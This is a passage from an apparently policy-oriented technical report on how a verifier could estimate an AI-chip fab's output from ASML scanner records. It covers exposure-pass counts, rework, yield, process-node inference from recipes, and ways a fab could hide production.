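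To draw that last chart, ASML needed an annual count for each scanner that might have passed the mark. A scanner in the example fab would pass it in 167 days. Suppose ASML had annual counts for that fab, and the fab declared only 2,000 of the 3,000 passes that each scanner makes per day. The fab's declaration would total 7.3 million passes a year, while ASML's count would total 10.95 million. Comparing the two totals would reveal that a third of the passes were undeclared, without requiring reticle names or recipes.

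Maas and colleagues don't say how ASML obtained the counts. The scanners may send them automatically, service engineers may read them on site, or customers may report them. The slides thank people at customers, among others, which is consistent with all three methods. The method matters because a count that the fab reports to ASML is only the fab's own declaration, passed on by ASML. A count that ASML's software takes from the event log is harder to falsify, although it still comes from a machine in the fab's possession.

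ASML could probably work out the counts from event logs and lot tables like the ones Liu used. The company's knowledge of output extends beyond EUV machines, since Nijenhuis had productivity data from ASML for older dry scanners.

There is much less evidence about reticle names. The columns that Liu printed recorded reticle changes but not reticle names. No public source establishes or rules out that reticle names routinely reach ASML. An engineer who views a scanner's screen remotely might well see the name of the current job or reticle, but that would be much less useful than a stored record.

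It is also uncertain whether recipes reach ASML. The secureWISE scheduler can move recipe files within a fab, so the obstacle to sending them further is permission rather than technology. The Taipei Times reported in 2024 that ASML says it cannot access its customers' proprietary data. ASML presumably uses "proprietary" narrowly, since many chipmakers would also apply the word to each scanner's daily output, though it describes recipes more naturally.

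ASML's annual report also describes a virtual computing platform that combines "all the data from lithography and metrology systems" to run the company's process-control software. The report doesn't say where the platform runs. If it runs on computers in the fab, ASML's software may process recipes and measurements there without ASML ever receiving them.

ASML sometimes gets more detail for a particular study, such as the overlay measurements in van Garderen's thesis, but a verifier can learn little from a research data set about what ASML routinely downloads.

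| Record | Does it reach ASML? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Event logs | Yes, from thousands of machines | TU Eindhoven |
| Errors and downtime | Yes | Berghuis |
| Rejected wafers and aborted lots | At least some, but the data are inconsistent | Berghuis |
| Exposure passes per EUV scanner | Yes, at least for the busiest ones; method unknown | Maas and colleagues |
| Reticle names | Unknown | None found either way |
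| Recipes | Unknown; the fab can block access | PDF Solutions |
| Dose and focus for each field | Unknown | None found either way |

An agreement could resolve the unknowns by requiring ASML to list the data fields it receives from each fab. A verifier would need this list before deciding whether to request ASML's copy of the data, and the list would reveal far less than the data itself.

### Where ASML has little or no view

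ASML can lose track of fairly large physical changes even to machines it built, such as the wafer-table replacements that Nijenhuis studied. ASML's existing method inferred a replacement from diagnostic tests in its standard recovery procedure. Those tests may never appear in the data if a customer with an older dry machine fits another supplier's table or follows a different procedure.

The method therefore reported replacements too readily early in a table's life, and it missed many tables that had run until they failed. Nijenhuis's records outside the 64 confirmed cases were unlabelled, so some of them contained unconfirmed replacements.

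Nijenhuis's model did better than the old method because it also used the machine's productivity and a measurement called wafer table push time, neither of which depends on which procedure the customer follows. The model's true accuracy is hard to establish, though, because some of the test records were unlabelled. If the model indicates a replacement in one of these records, it may be wrong, or it may have found a replacement that ASML never heard about.

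These customers left ASML guessing just by buying a part elsewhere or repairing a machine in their own way, without necessarily hiding anything. A fab that wanted to mislead a verifier could do the same things on purpose. The study also suggests a remedy, which is to favor data that a machine produces whenever it runs, rather than data that appear only if staff follow a procedure.

Older scanners are a large part of the world's stock. ASML states in its annual report that about 95 per cent of the systems it sold in the last 30 years are still in use, some by new owners, but it doesn't state how many still send it data. Most of these machines can't print the finest layers of an AI chip, but a fab can use some of them for the less demanding layers. ASML's data would also leave out any Nikon or Canon scanners in the same fab, so its total for the fab could be too low even if the data for every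 ASML machine were accurate.

### The reported remote shut-off

In May 2024 the Taipei Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that ASML and TSMC could disable TSMC's EUV scanners if China invaded Taiwan. According to the sources, ASML can shut the scanners off remotely and had reassured the Dutch government about this. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. Data Center Dynamics' *ASML adds remote kill switch to TSMC's EUV machines*, which attributes the story to Bloomberg, notes that nobody has disclosed in detail how the shut-off would work. The Taipei Times says the Netherlands ran simulations of an invasion, while Data Center Dynamics says ASML ran them.

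If the report is true, ASML has some means of affecting a scanner from outside the fab. The shut-off might use the authorised commands on Gerhardt's list, though no source connects the two. It might equally depend on an update or permission that ASML has to renew, in which case a scanner could stop because the renewal didn't arrive. Neither design would require ASML to know what the scanner had been printing, so the ability to stop a machine is weak evidence that anyone monitors its production.

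The same sources told the Taipei Times that EUV scanners soon stop working without ASML's spare parts. Parts orders therefore give a verifier a modest check that needs no data connection, because a fab that keeps ordering parts is probably still running its scanners. They are less useful for measuring how much the scanners run. Customers such as TSMC do some routine maintenance themselves under joint service contracts, so ASML's service visits would understate the work done on the machines.

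The report also gives governments a reason to distrust the connection. A state that believes ASML could switch off its scanners over the service network may want to cut the link in a crisis, when other states would most want to know what its fabs are making. A verifier who relies on ASML's copy of the records would then lose that source. A link that can only send data out of the fab might help, because it could supply production figures without letting anyone use it to switch off the scanners. But ASML's engineers would then need another route for remote repairs and software updates.

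## Turning exposure counts into wafers and chips

The draft agreements would limit chips, but a scanner counts exposure passes. A verifier could convert passes into chips in two ways. The coarser method needs only the total number of passes, which ASML may already have for some fabs. The finer method counts the passes on one chosen layer, so the verifier has to know which layer each pass printed.

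### Dividing the total by the passes each wafer needs

The coarse method is a single division:

finished wafers = P / n

where P is the number of passes in a period and n is the number of passes one finished wafer needs on the scanners in question. The example fab's ten EUV scanners make 3,000 passes a day each, which comes to 10.95 million a year. If every wafer needs 20 EUV exposures, the fab finishes 547,500 wafers a year, or 1,500 a day.

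That is slightly too many, because some passes don't contribute to a finished wafer. When engineers find a bad overlay error, they can strip the resist and print the layer again, which they call rework. Scanners also expose test wafers. Some product wafers break or fail an inspection partway through, and others are still unfinished when the year ends. A fuller formula allows for all of this:

finished wafers = (P − T − S − ΔQ) / (n × (1 + r))

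Here T is the number of passes on test and development wafers, and S is the number of passes on wafers that the fab later scrapped. The rework rate r is the number of repeat passes for each pass that a wafer needs. ΔQ is the change over the period in the number of passes completed on unfinished wafers.

Rework of 2 per cent alone lowers the example fab's output to 536,765 wafers. Fabs rarely publish the other quantities, so suppose that 4 per cent of passes (438,000) go to test wafers, that the fab scraps 10,000 wafers after an average of ten passes each, and that its unfinished stock contains 200,000 more passes in December than in January. Output is then about 500,600 wafers, nearly 9 per cent below the figure from simple division.

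Unfinished wafers matter most when a fab is growing, because in a fab with steady output the opening and closing stocks nearly cancel. Turning a wafer into finished chips can take up to six months, according to ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its 2025 annual report. Suppose the example fab had opened on 1 January, started 1,500 wafers a day, and needed four months to finish each one. By year-end it would have finished 367,500 wafers, with another 180,000 in progress. If each wafer's 20 passes were spread evenly over the four months, the scanners would have logged 9.15 million passes. Dividing by 20 would give 457,500 wafers, about a quarter too many.

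A dishonest fab would want to overstate T and S. Each percentage point of passes it relabels as testing lowers the estimate by about 5,500 wafers. A verifier could ask the fab to keep its scrapped wafers for a while so that inspectors can count them.

### How many exposures a wafer needs

The number of exposures per wafer, n, affects the wafer estimate much more than rework does. With 10.95 million passes, the estimate is 608,333 wafers at 18 exposures per wafer and 497,727 at 22.

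Published figures for advanced processors vary more widely than that. TSMC's 5 nm process, N5, uses up to 14 EUV layers, according to AnandTech's *TSMC Roadmap Update*. SemiWiki, reporting on a 2022 presentation by ASML, put foundries' 3 nm processes at about 20. TSMC's original 3 nm process, N3, uses up to 25, according to AnandTech's *TSMC Details 3nm Evolution*. Samsung uses 20 at 3 nm and plans a number in the high twenties at 2 nm, according to TrendForce's *Samsung's 2nm Node Will Reportedly Feature 30% More EUV Layers* (2024). The number of layers is also a clue to the process node. A verifier who assumed 20 exposures per wafer at a fab that used 14 would undercount its wafers by 30 per cent.

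The number of exposures can also exceed the number of layers, because TSMC prints some of N3's EUV layers in two exposures. If the 25 are layers, and four of them need two exposures, each wafer makes 29 passes. AnandTech reported that N3E, TSMC's cheaper variant, drops some EUV layers and all EUV double patterning, so two customers' "3 nm" wafers may need different numbers of passes in the same fab. For a mixture of products, n has to be an average weighted by the number of wafers of each. A fab that makes equal numbers of wafers with 20 and 25 exposures has an n of 22.5.

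New equipment can change n without changing output. High-NA EUV scanners, ASML's newest type, have a numerical aperture of 0.55 instead of 0.33 and can print finer patterns in one exposure. Malik's *The Future Of EUV* reports that Intel found one High-NA exposure can replace three. Suppose the example fab used High-NA machines for three layers that had each needed three exposures. Each wafer would then need 14 EUV passes instead of 20, and the same 547,500 wafers would need 7.67 million passes in total. A verifier who still divided by 20 would conclude that production had fallen by 30 per cent.

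A fab without EUV needs a different conversion factor. AnandTech reported in a 2020 article on TSMC's EUV fleet that one EUV layer typically replaced three or four DUV layers. At that ratio, replacing 20 EUV exposures would take 60 to 80 DUV exposures, in addition to those for the layers that fabs print with DUV anyway.

### Rated speeds and real output

A verifier without logs could try to estimate P from the number of scanners and their rated speeds. The table compares published speeds with the example fab's 3,000 passes a day.

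| Scanner | Wafers per hour | Most passes in 24 hours | 3,000 passes as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| NXE:3600D | 160 | 3,840 | 78% |
| NXE:3800E | 220 | 5,280 | 57% |
| EXE:5200B (High-NA), specification | 175 | 4,200 | 71% |
| EXE:5200B, result reported in 2026 | 135 | 3,240 | 93% |

Maas and colleagues report that the NXE ratings assume 96 full fields per wafer as well as the 30-millijoule dose. They also report that ASML got 185 wafers an hour from a 3600D at that dose with a more reflective mirror in the light source. In ASML's annual report, the chief executive gives the 3800E's rate as 230 wafers an hour instead of 220.

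The older NXE:3400C gives a rough idea of how much dose matters. Tom's Hardware's *AMSL* reported a speed of 170 wafers an hour for it, probably at 20 millijoules, the dose ASML used in its charts at the time. At 30 millijoules the machine managed about 135, judging by ASML's statement that the 3600D is 15 to 20 per cent more productive. Those speeds correspond to 21.2 and 26.7 seconds per wafer. A straight line through the two points gives

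seconds per wafer ≈ 10.2 + 0.55 × dose

The constant covers everything that takes the same time at any dose, such as moving the wafer. At 60 millijoules the formula gives 43 seconds, or about 84 wafers an hour, about half the advertised 170. The model is crude because it rests on only two points, but it shows why a verifier needs to know the dose before calling a scanner's output suspiciously low. The same relationship means that a lower dose raises output. AnandTech's *TSMC Outlines Path to EUV Success* reports that TSMC doubled the wafers per day from each EUV machine between 2019 and 2023, partly by optimising the dose and the resist.

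The two figures for the EXE:5200B are harder to reconcile. *Intel completes acceptance testing of ASML's EXE:5200B high-NA EUV scanner* (van Gerven, 2025) lists 175 wafers an hour among the specifications the machine had to meet, but *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end* (van Gerven, 2026) gives 135 as the result of acceptance testing. The two figures may describe different modes or doses. TrendForce's *ASML Advances High-NA EUV Toward HVM* (2026) attaches the 135 to an operating mode called "AB", and says that ASML's roadmap reaches 180 in that mode by the end of the decade but more than 210 in another, called "AA".

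Scanners also stop for maintenance and repairs. High-NA machines were available for work 84 per cent of the time in July 2026, according to van Gerven, and ASML was aiming for 90 per cent by the end of the year. At 135 wafers an hour and 84 per cent availability, a scanner can make about 2,720 passes a day. If the example fab's machines were of this type, they could not sustain its 3,000 a day at that speed and availability, and a verifier could reject the log without inside knowledge of the fab.

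Even an exact capacity figure wouldn't be enough to determine output. In 2020 TSMC estimated that it had about half of the world's EUV machines but had produced about 60 per cent of all EUV wafers, so its machines had each processed, on average, about one and a half times as many wafers as machines elsewhere. AnandTech reports that TSMC's EUV fleet grew tenfold between 2019 and 2023, while its EUV wafer output grew thirtyfold. A verifier who assumed that output had grown in proportion to the number of machines would have missed two-thirds of TSMC's 2023 EUV output.

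### Trying the method on public totals

In *Assessing EUV Wafer Output*, Chen (2023) made a similar calculation for the whole world. Chen took ASML's cumulative totals of EUV wafers exposed, filled in the missing quarters with a fitted curve, and divided by the number of machines shipped. This gave 904 wafers per machine per day for the last quarter of 2022, or fewer than 40 an hour. Maas and colleagues' later total allows an update without a fitted curve. The cumulative total rose from 111 million at the end of 2022 to 124 million three months later, or about 780 wafers per machine per day.

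Both averages are far below the record of more than 3,000. Chen considers several explanations, including idle machines, development work and doses above 100 millijoules. High doses alone are unlikely to explain the gap, because the straight line above implies that a 3400C would still run at about 55 wafers an hour even at 100 millijoules, and newer machines are faster.

ASML's own slides suggest that the world average is better explained by a mix of busy production scanners and machines that hardly ran. The 51 scanners that each exposed more than half a million wafers in 2022 made at least 25.5 million of that year's 52 million passes. The number of machines ASML had shipped averaged about 154 over the year, so the other 103 can have averaged no more than about 700 passes a day. Some were probably still being installed, since machines are counted from when they ship, and others were in development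 labs. The world average would therefore be a poor yardstick for any particular fab.

The same totals allow a rough test of the division by n. Chen cites a monthly output of up to 150,000 wafers for TSMC and, in one scenario, takes this to be 60 per cent of the world's EUV wafers, which implies a total of 250,000. At 904 passes a day each, the machines shipped by late 2022 made about 4.7 million passes a month. If the 250,000 wafers needed 14 exposures each, as on N5, they account for 3.5 million of those passes. That leaves 1.2 million, or about a quarter, for memory chips, development, tests and rework, which is plausible. (One of Chen's scenarios requires 57 EUV exposures per wafer, but a number that high is unnecessary if ASML's "wafers" are passes.) The method gives the right order of magnitude, but with inputs this rough it could not have detected a hidden fab of ordinary size.

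The newest totals, for High-NA machines, show that a total can mean little while a technology is new. Customers had run more than 400,000 wafers on these machines by the end of 2025, according to ASML's annual report, although Malik puts the total at 500,000 that December. By mid-July 2026 it had passed 1.35 million. Ten machines were running by September. If all ten had run since January, each would have averaged between 440 and 490 passes a day, about 15 per cent of its capacity at 135 wafers an hour.

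Most of the High-NA passes seem to be Intel's. Intel announced in September 2026 that it had processed more than a million wafers on these machines. That total includes early tool testing, research and development, and volume production of select layers for some of its processors. Without a breakdown, outsiders can't convert it into a number of processors. Converting even the production share would require an unusual n, because a wafer with one High-NA layer makes only one pass on a High-NA scanner and many more on other machines.

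### Following a single layer

The finer method avoids n by counting one layer that every wafer receives once:

wafers through layer k = Eₖ − Rₖ − Tₖ

Eₖ is the number of passes that printed layer k, Rₖ the number that repeated it after rework, and Tₖ the number on test wafers. If the log reliably identifies individual wafers, the verifier can count the different product wafers that received the layer, so repeat passes don't add to the total. In the example fab, the count for each layer should be 1,500 wafers a day, or 60 full lots.

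The verifier should choose a layer that every product in the fab has, which rules out the EUV layers that N3E dropped. If the fab prints the layer in two exposures, the verifier should count only one of them. A late layer is a better guide to finished wafers than an early one, since fewer wafers fail after it. The fab may also print the layer on more than one kind of machine. According to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026), Intel has qualified certain layers of its 18A process on High-NA scanners as well as on the standard NXE type. A count from the NXE machines alone would miss every wafer whose layer was printed on a High-NA scanner.

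Counting several layers makes a further check possible, because wafers that leave one layer should turn up at the next. The number waiting between them follows from the records:

closing stock = opening stock + wafers leaving layer k − wafers reaching layer k + 1 − scrap

Suppose that in one month 45,000 of the example fab's wafers leave layer 7 and 42,000 reach layer 8, while the fab reports scrapping 300. The stock between the two layers should have grown by 2,700 wafers, enough to fill 108 carriers. An inspector can count them. If they aren't there, the fab has scrapped more than it reported, layer 8 has been printed somewhere else, or the layer 8 records are incomplete. A calculated stock below zero is even more telling, because it means wafers reached layer 8 without any record of layer 7.

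This check works badly against a fab that removes the same wafers from the records of every layer. If the example fab hid a third of its wafers this way, the records would show 1,000 wafers a day at each layer, and the layers would agree. A pass total from a source the fab doesn't control would still reveal the missing third, so the total is worth having even when per-layer counts are available.

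Layer counts reveal more of the fab's confidential information than a pass total does. A pass total shows how busy the scanners are, while layer counts also show the order of the process steps and, if they are broken down by product, how much each customer is buying.

### Wafers that move between buildings

Both methods can fail if the verifier counts one site at a time. SMIC's two linked fabs show how this could happen. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, SemiAnalysis, 2024) describes them as effectively one fab with a continuous cleanroom, though American export rules treat them as two. One building is on a US list of restricted companies and sites because of its advanced chips. The other can import equipment more freely because it officially runs only older processes. Based on the layout and the incentives, Patel and colleagues believe that the two buildings share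 wafers over a connecting bridge, but they give no count of wafers crossing it.

SMIC has no EUV scanners, but the arithmetic is the same with the example fab's numbers. If six of the ten scanners are in building A and print the first 12 EUV layers, and the other four are in building B and print the remaining eight, every wafer crosses the bridge once.

If only building A is under inspection, its scanners record 6.57 million passes a year. Dividing by 20 gives 328,500 wafers, 40 per cent below the true number of 547,500. Counting passes for a single layer gives the true number if that layer is exposed in A, and zero if it is exposed in B. If both buildings are under inspection and each one's count includes every wafer it handled, adding the counts gives 1,095,000, twice the real output.

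Tracking layers would reveal the problem, because A's wafers would all stop after layer 12. The verifier could then treat the two buildings as one fab, with one set of records that includes the overhead track between them. This is harder when the buildings have formally separate owners. Patel and colleagues describe Pengjin, an unlisted company building a cleanroom across the street from PXW, a restricted chipmaker in what they call Huawei's fab network. Wafer carriers can cross a street without a bridge, so a verifier should define a fab by where its wafers go, even if the buildings have different owners on paper.

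### From wafers to working chips

A die is the piece of silicon that becomes one chip. To get from wafers to working dies, a verifier needs two more numbers:

working dies = finished wafers × die sites per wafer × yield

where yield is the share of dies that work. The largest AI chips nearly fill an exposure field, so a "reticle-sized" die has an area of up to 858 square millimetres. Rectangles don't fit neatly into a circle, and a 300-millimetre wafer holds only about 60 whole dies of that size. At this rate the example fab's 547,500 wafers contain about 32.9 million die sites.

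The log contains more fields than there are sites for complete reticle-sized dies, because fabs also expose fields that hang over the edge of the wafer. The 96 full fields in ASML's speed ratings, for example, have a larger total area than the wafer. Of the 80 fields on each of the example fab's wafers, about 20 can't produce a complete reticle-sized die. A verifier who multiplied wafers by fields would get 43.8 million sites, a third too many. Smaller dies increase the number of sites, since several fit into one field and some of those in the edge fields are complete.

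Large dies also have lower yields, because each one has more area in which a defect can fall. The simplest model assumes that defects land at random and that any one of them ruins the die:

yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the die's area in square centimetres and D is the number of defects per square centimetre. With one defect per ten square centimetres, about 90 per cent of dies with an area of one square centimetre work, but only 42 per cent of reticle-sized dies. At half that defect density the figure for the large die rises to 65 per cent, and at double it falls to 18. In practice chip designers can often switch off a faulty section and sell the rest, so the yield of saleable chips is higher than the formula suggests.

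Chipmakers keep their defect densities confidential. According to AnandTech, TSMC has said that N3E's defect density is roughly equal to N5's at the same age, but this only helps someone who already knows the figure for N5. For SMIC, Patel and colleagues have only rumours that yields on large dies are poor.

The next table shows how much the uncertainty matters for the example fab. Its figures use assumed values of 2 per cent rework and 60 sites per wafer, and exclude test wafers, scrap and changes in stock.

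| EUV exposures per wafer | Wafers a year | Die sites | Working dies at 40% yield | At 60% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 596,405 | 35.8 million | 14.3 million | 21.5 million | 28.6 million |
| 20 | 536,765 | 32.2 million | 12.9 million | 19.3 million | 25.8 million |
| 22 | 487,968 | 29.3 million | 11.7 million | 17.6 million | 23.4 million |

The same pass total is compatible with anything from 11.7 million to 28.6 million working dies, and most of that range comes from yield. Scanners can't measure yield, because the fab tests the dies after the last layer. With 20 exposures per wafer, a fab that achieved a 60 per cent yield but declared 40 per cent could hide about 6.4 million working dies a year without falsifying any scanner records. An agreement could avoid this problem by capping wafers or die sites. If it caps chips, the verifier will need test results and some way of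 confirming that the fab destroyed the dies that failed.

### Memory chips and packaging

AI chips need large amounts of memory, mostly DRAM, and the factors for processors don't apply to DRAM because it uses far fewer EUV exposures. *ASML Investor Day takeaways* (van Gerven, 2024) reports ASML's figure of five exposures per wafer in 2025, rising to between seven and ten in 2030, or fewer if memory makers adopt High-NA. If the example fab made DRAM with five EUV exposures per wafer, its 10.95 million passes would mean 2.19 million wafers a year, four times the estimate for processors. At ten exposures per wafer, it would make 1.1 million.

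The factor is already changing because memory makers are adding EUV layers to their current generations, 1b and 1c, as they replace DUV multiple patterning with single EUV exposures, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*. A plant that makes both generations could need a different value of n for each. Because most DRAM layers still use DUV, it may be better to count exposures of a late DUV layer that every wafer receives. Memory dies are also much smaller than AI processors, and high-bandwidth memory stacks several of them, so the die count must be divided by the number of dies per stack to give finished stacks.

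Packaging changes the count again, because some AI chips contain two or more processor dies. If the example fab's 19.3 million working dies are packaged in pairs and 5 per cent of the packages fail, about 9.2 million finished AI chips remain. The fab's scanners record neither the pairing nor the failures. Some packaging plants have their own scanners. In 2025 ASML shipped the XT:260, its first model designed for advanced packaging, which prints larger and coarser patterns. Its logs could help count the wafers a packaging plant processes, but counting the finished chips that work would still require the plant's test records.

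## Telling the process node and the product from recipes and reticles

A wafer count is of little use unless the verifier knows which chips are on the wafers. The calculations so far took the number of exposures per wafer and the die size as given, but a fab's records contain clues to both. Recipe settings such as illumination and dose depend mainly on the manufacturing process, so they help identify the node. The reticle and field layout depend on the customer's design and can help identify the product, though this evidence is much weaker.

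### Working backwards from the pattern

The resolution formula gives the half-pitch of a single exposure as k₁ × λ / NA. ASML gives 0.25 as the physical limit for k₁, which puts the smallest half-pitch at about 36 nanometres for immersion DUV and 10 for EUV. Production layers have somewhat larger half-pitches because the image loses contrast as k₁ approaches its limit. At an easier k₁ of 0.32, the same machines print half-pitches of about 46 and 13 nanometres.

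A verifier would mostly solve the formula for k₁, which gives k₁ = half-pitch × NA / λ. If k₁ is below 0.25, a single exposure can't have printed the layer. The table gives k₁ for the finest wires on several generations of processor. The half-pitches are approximate because they vary between manufacturers.

| Node | Half-pitch of finest wires | k₁ with immersion DUV | Fewest DUV exposures | k₁ with EUV |
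|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 45 nm | 0.31 | 1 | 1.10 |
| 16 nm | 32 nm | 0.22 | 2 | 0.78 |
| 7 nm | 20 nm | 0.14 | 2 | 0.49 |
| 5 nm | 14 nm | 0.10 | 3 | 0.34 |
| 3 nm | 11.5 nm | 0.08 | 4 | 0.28 |

The last row helps explain why TSMC exposes some N3 layers twice even with EUV. This test can't separate TSMC's 20 nm process from its 16 nm process, because both have wires at the same pitch and they differ mainly in the shape of their transistors.

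The names in the first column are the weakest part of the table. Patel and colleagues describe how the Chinese memory maker CXMT escaped US export controls on DRAM with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less. A 2023 rule changed how half-pitch is calculated, which put CXMT's chips just above the limit, and the company renamed its process "19nm" without changing it. The US export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, later switched to physical measurements. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that the bureau's first figures came from an industry roadmap, a theoretical model that didn't match the DRAM that factories actually made. The bureau had to raise the limit on memory-cell area from 0.0019 to 0.0026 square micrometres. An agreement that restricts a node should therefore define it by dimensions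 measured on real chips.

### Illumination, dose and overlay

A scanner's log doesn't list the half-pitch. The verifier could take it from the fab's declaration, measure it on a finished chip, or estimate it from the illumination setting in the recipe.

Engineers choose the angles from which light strikes the reticle. For a layer of parallel lines, a good choice is often a dipole, which is two spots of light on opposite sides of the optical axis. Finer lines spread the light more widely, so the spots have to sit further out for the lens to catch enough of it. For evenly spaced lines the best position is

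σ = λ / (2 × pitch × NA)

where σ is the distance of each spot from the centre of the lens, from 0 at the centre to 1 at the edge, and the pitch is twice the half-pitch. The formula also works in reverse. If a recipe for an immersion scanner puts the spots at 0.89, the pitch is 193 / (2 × 0.89 × 1.35), or about 80 nanometres. This is double the pitch of the finest wires on a 7 nm chip, which is what a verifier should expect if the fab prints every second wire in one exposure and the rest in another. An EUV recipe that prints all the same wires at once would put the spots near 0.51.

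In practice, illumination settings are often less regular. ASML's *Pushing k1 further* describes how fabs tune the illumination together with optical proximity correction, which distorts the pattern on the reticle so that it prints correctly on the wafer. The resulting illumination can be an irregular patch of light with no obvious spots. It still gives a rough idea of the layer's tightest pitch, but the verifier needs the recipe itself, which foundries guard closely.

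Dose is a weaker clue because it depends on the resist as well as the size of the features. At 30 millijoules per square centimetre, about 20 EUV photons land on each square nanometre. A contact hole 20 nanometres square receives about 8,200 photons, with a random variation of about 1.1 per cent from hole to hole. At the same dose, a hole half as wide receives a quarter as many, and the variation doubles to 2.2 per cent. The fab would have to quadruple the dose to bring the variation back to 1.1 per cent. Fine layers therefore tend to need a higher dose, but a fab that finds a better resist can lower the dose without changing the product.

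The overlay tolerance is more useful, particularly for split layers. Suppose a fab prints wires 20 nanometres wide, with gaps of 20 nanometres, in two exposures. If the second exposure lands 3 nanometres off, the gaps alternate between 17 and 23 nanometres. The fab must therefore align the two exposures to within a few nanometres. The US rule also treats overlay as a sign of capability, since it added controls on parts and software that improve the overlay of DUV scanners or let them print finer features.

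### SMIC's 7 nm chips as a pattern of split exposures

SMIC makes 7 nm-class chips with DUV alone, so its scanner records should contain many layers split across several exposures. According to the American Enterprise Institute, a modern 7 nm processor goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and a fab without EUV has to double or quadruple the dozen or so most critical ones. If the 80 steps count each layer once and 12 of them need splitting, doubling brings the total to 92 passes and quadrupling brings it to 116. The institute estimates that Chinese fabs use 1.5 to 2 times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV.

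In a log, a split layer would appear as two exposures of the same wafer, with different reticles but almost the same illumination and dose. Between the exposures, the wafer leaves the scanner for etching and a new coat of resist. A reworked wafer also returns to the scanner, but normally for exposure with the same reticle. The next layer of wires uses a new reticle too, but on advanced chips the wires in neighbouring layers usually run at right angles, so dipole illumination would turn by 90 degrees. With wafer identities, reticle identities and illumination settings, a verifier could probably pick out most split layers.

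Self-aligned patterning is harder to spot. The fab prints widely spaced lines, coats their edges with another material and removes the originals, which leaves twice as many lines. Doing this twice gives four times as many. The scanner makes one exposure for the lines and a few more to cut them, while the deposition and etching machines form the fine pattern. A verifier who applied the dipole formula to that one exposure would get a pitch two or four times too coarse and might mistake a 7 nm layer for one from an older process. The extra cutting exposures are the main warning sign, but they are not conclusive, because some 28 nm processes also use one to trim the transistor gates.

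A pattern of split exposures can identify a generation of technology but not the company using it. TSMC made its first 7 nm chips, in 2018, without EUV. The scanner model is also a weak guide to the process node, since SMIC has tested a machine designed for 28 nm chips on 7 nm production, and possibly on 5 nm, according to the American Enterprise Institute. SMIC's 5 nm process would leave an even clearer pattern, because its finest wires need at least three DUV exposures. The institute estimates that this process costs 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's equivalent, with yields as low as 20 per cent.

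### From the node to the product

According to Patel and colleagues, SMIC uses its 7 nm-class process for both the Kirin 9000S, a phone chip, and the Ascend 910B, an AI processor. Chips made on one process follow the same rules for feature size and spacing, so the two products probably have very similar doses, illumination settings and overlay tolerances. A verifier has to look at the layout to tell them apart.

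The field size in the recipe sets an upper limit on die size. If the fields measure 20 by 15 millimetres, no ordinary die on that wafer can be larger than 300 square millimetres. A large field is less informative, because fabs fit as many dies into it as they can. Six phone chips of 10 by 10.5 millimetres, in two columns of three, would fill a field of 20 by 31.5 millimetres. Epoch AI puts each of the two processor dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C at about 665 square millimetres, and one die of that size could fill a field of 21 by 31.7 millimetres. The scanner would step across the wafer in almost the same pattern for both products.

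The alignment marks may help show whether a field holds one die or several. Fabs usually put them in the scribe lines, the narrow strips between dies where a saw will later cut. A field with one die has scribe lines only around its edge, while the field with six phone chips has three more running through the middle. If the recipe lists a mark near the centre of the field, there is probably a scribe line there, and the field probably holds more than one die. The lack of such a mark doesn't show that the field holds only one die, because a fab can leave the inner scribe lines unmarked.

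Memory is easier to recognise because DRAM needs about five EUV exposures per wafer, compared with about 20 for a 3 nm-class processor, and around a dozen memory dies fit in one field. A fab that declared DRAM but logged 20 EUV exposures per wafer would need to explain the discrepancy.

Once the verifier knows the node and the die area, a simple estimate gives the number of transistors. The US rule defines it as

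approximate transistor count = transistors per square millimetre for the node × die area

and sets a threshold of 30 billion for everything in a finished package. (The threshold rises in later years for packages without high-bandwidth memory.) At an assumed 90 million transistors per square millimetre, typical of a 7 nm process, the imaginary phone chip has about 9.5 billion transistors and an Ascend 910C die about 60 billion. A single die passes the threshold at 333 square millimetres. On a 3 nm process with, say, 200 million per square millimetre, it passes at 150, which isn't far above the size of a phone chip. A fixed limit on die area would therefore need revising for every node.

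### Chips that are hard to tell apart

Many large chips, such as server processors, network switches and graphics chips for games, can approach the size of a scanner's exposure field without being AI chips. NVIDIA even sells the same graphics die, the AD102, in both gaming cards and data-centre cards, and no scanner record could show which card a particular die went into.

The opposite mistake is to overlook AI processors made from smaller dies. Huawei's Ascend 950, its main AI chip for 2026, has two processor dies of about 400 square millimetres instead of the 910C's two of 665. Epoch AI thinks the likely reason is yield. This fits the simple defect model, in which one defect per ten square centimetres leaves 51 per cent of the larger dies working and 67 per cent of the smaller ones. A rule that flagged dies above 600 square millimetres would have caught the 910C and missed the Ascend 950,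 even if Huawei wasn't trying to hide anything. The Bureau of Industry and Security worries that a customer could deliberately order a die just below the threshold and have another company package several together, so it counts transistors per package.

One reticle can also hold several products. Foundries already combine designs from different customers on a shared reticle to make prototypes cheaply. A full field could hold a square AI die, 20 millimetres on a side, and two of the imaginary phone chips, so every exposure would print both products. A verifier who classified the reticle as "phone chip" would miss one AI die per field.

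Different products can share layers. A designer who corrects a mistake or makes a variant often changes only a few layers of wiring and keeps the rest of the reticles. The shared layers can't show which version the fab was making, so a count by product has to use a layer on which the versions differ. If the versions differ only in which circuits are switched off after manufacture, there is no such layer.

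### What a reticle identifier is worth

A reticle identifier is usually a string of letters and digits that the reticle carries as a barcode. The fab, or the mask shop that writes the pattern, assigns it under the fab's own naming scheme, and the fab's software links it to a product, a layer and a version. No outside body issues these identifiers, so a verifier who finds "A4417-M2-03" in a log learns only that the fab uses that name for something.

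The names are still useful for sorting. Suppose the example fab prints one layer on 900 wafers a day with one reticle and on 600 with another. It may be making two products in a ratio of three to two, or one product with a duplicate reticle, since busy fabs keep spares. With 20 EUV exposures per wafer, five products need at least 100 EUV reticles before any spares, so a verifier would want a full list of reticles and their declared contents early on.

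The list of reticle names is reliable evidence of which chips were made only if someone has matched each name to a physical reticle, and each reticle to a design the parties have approved. Otherwise, a reticle for an AI chip could be listed under a phone chip's name.

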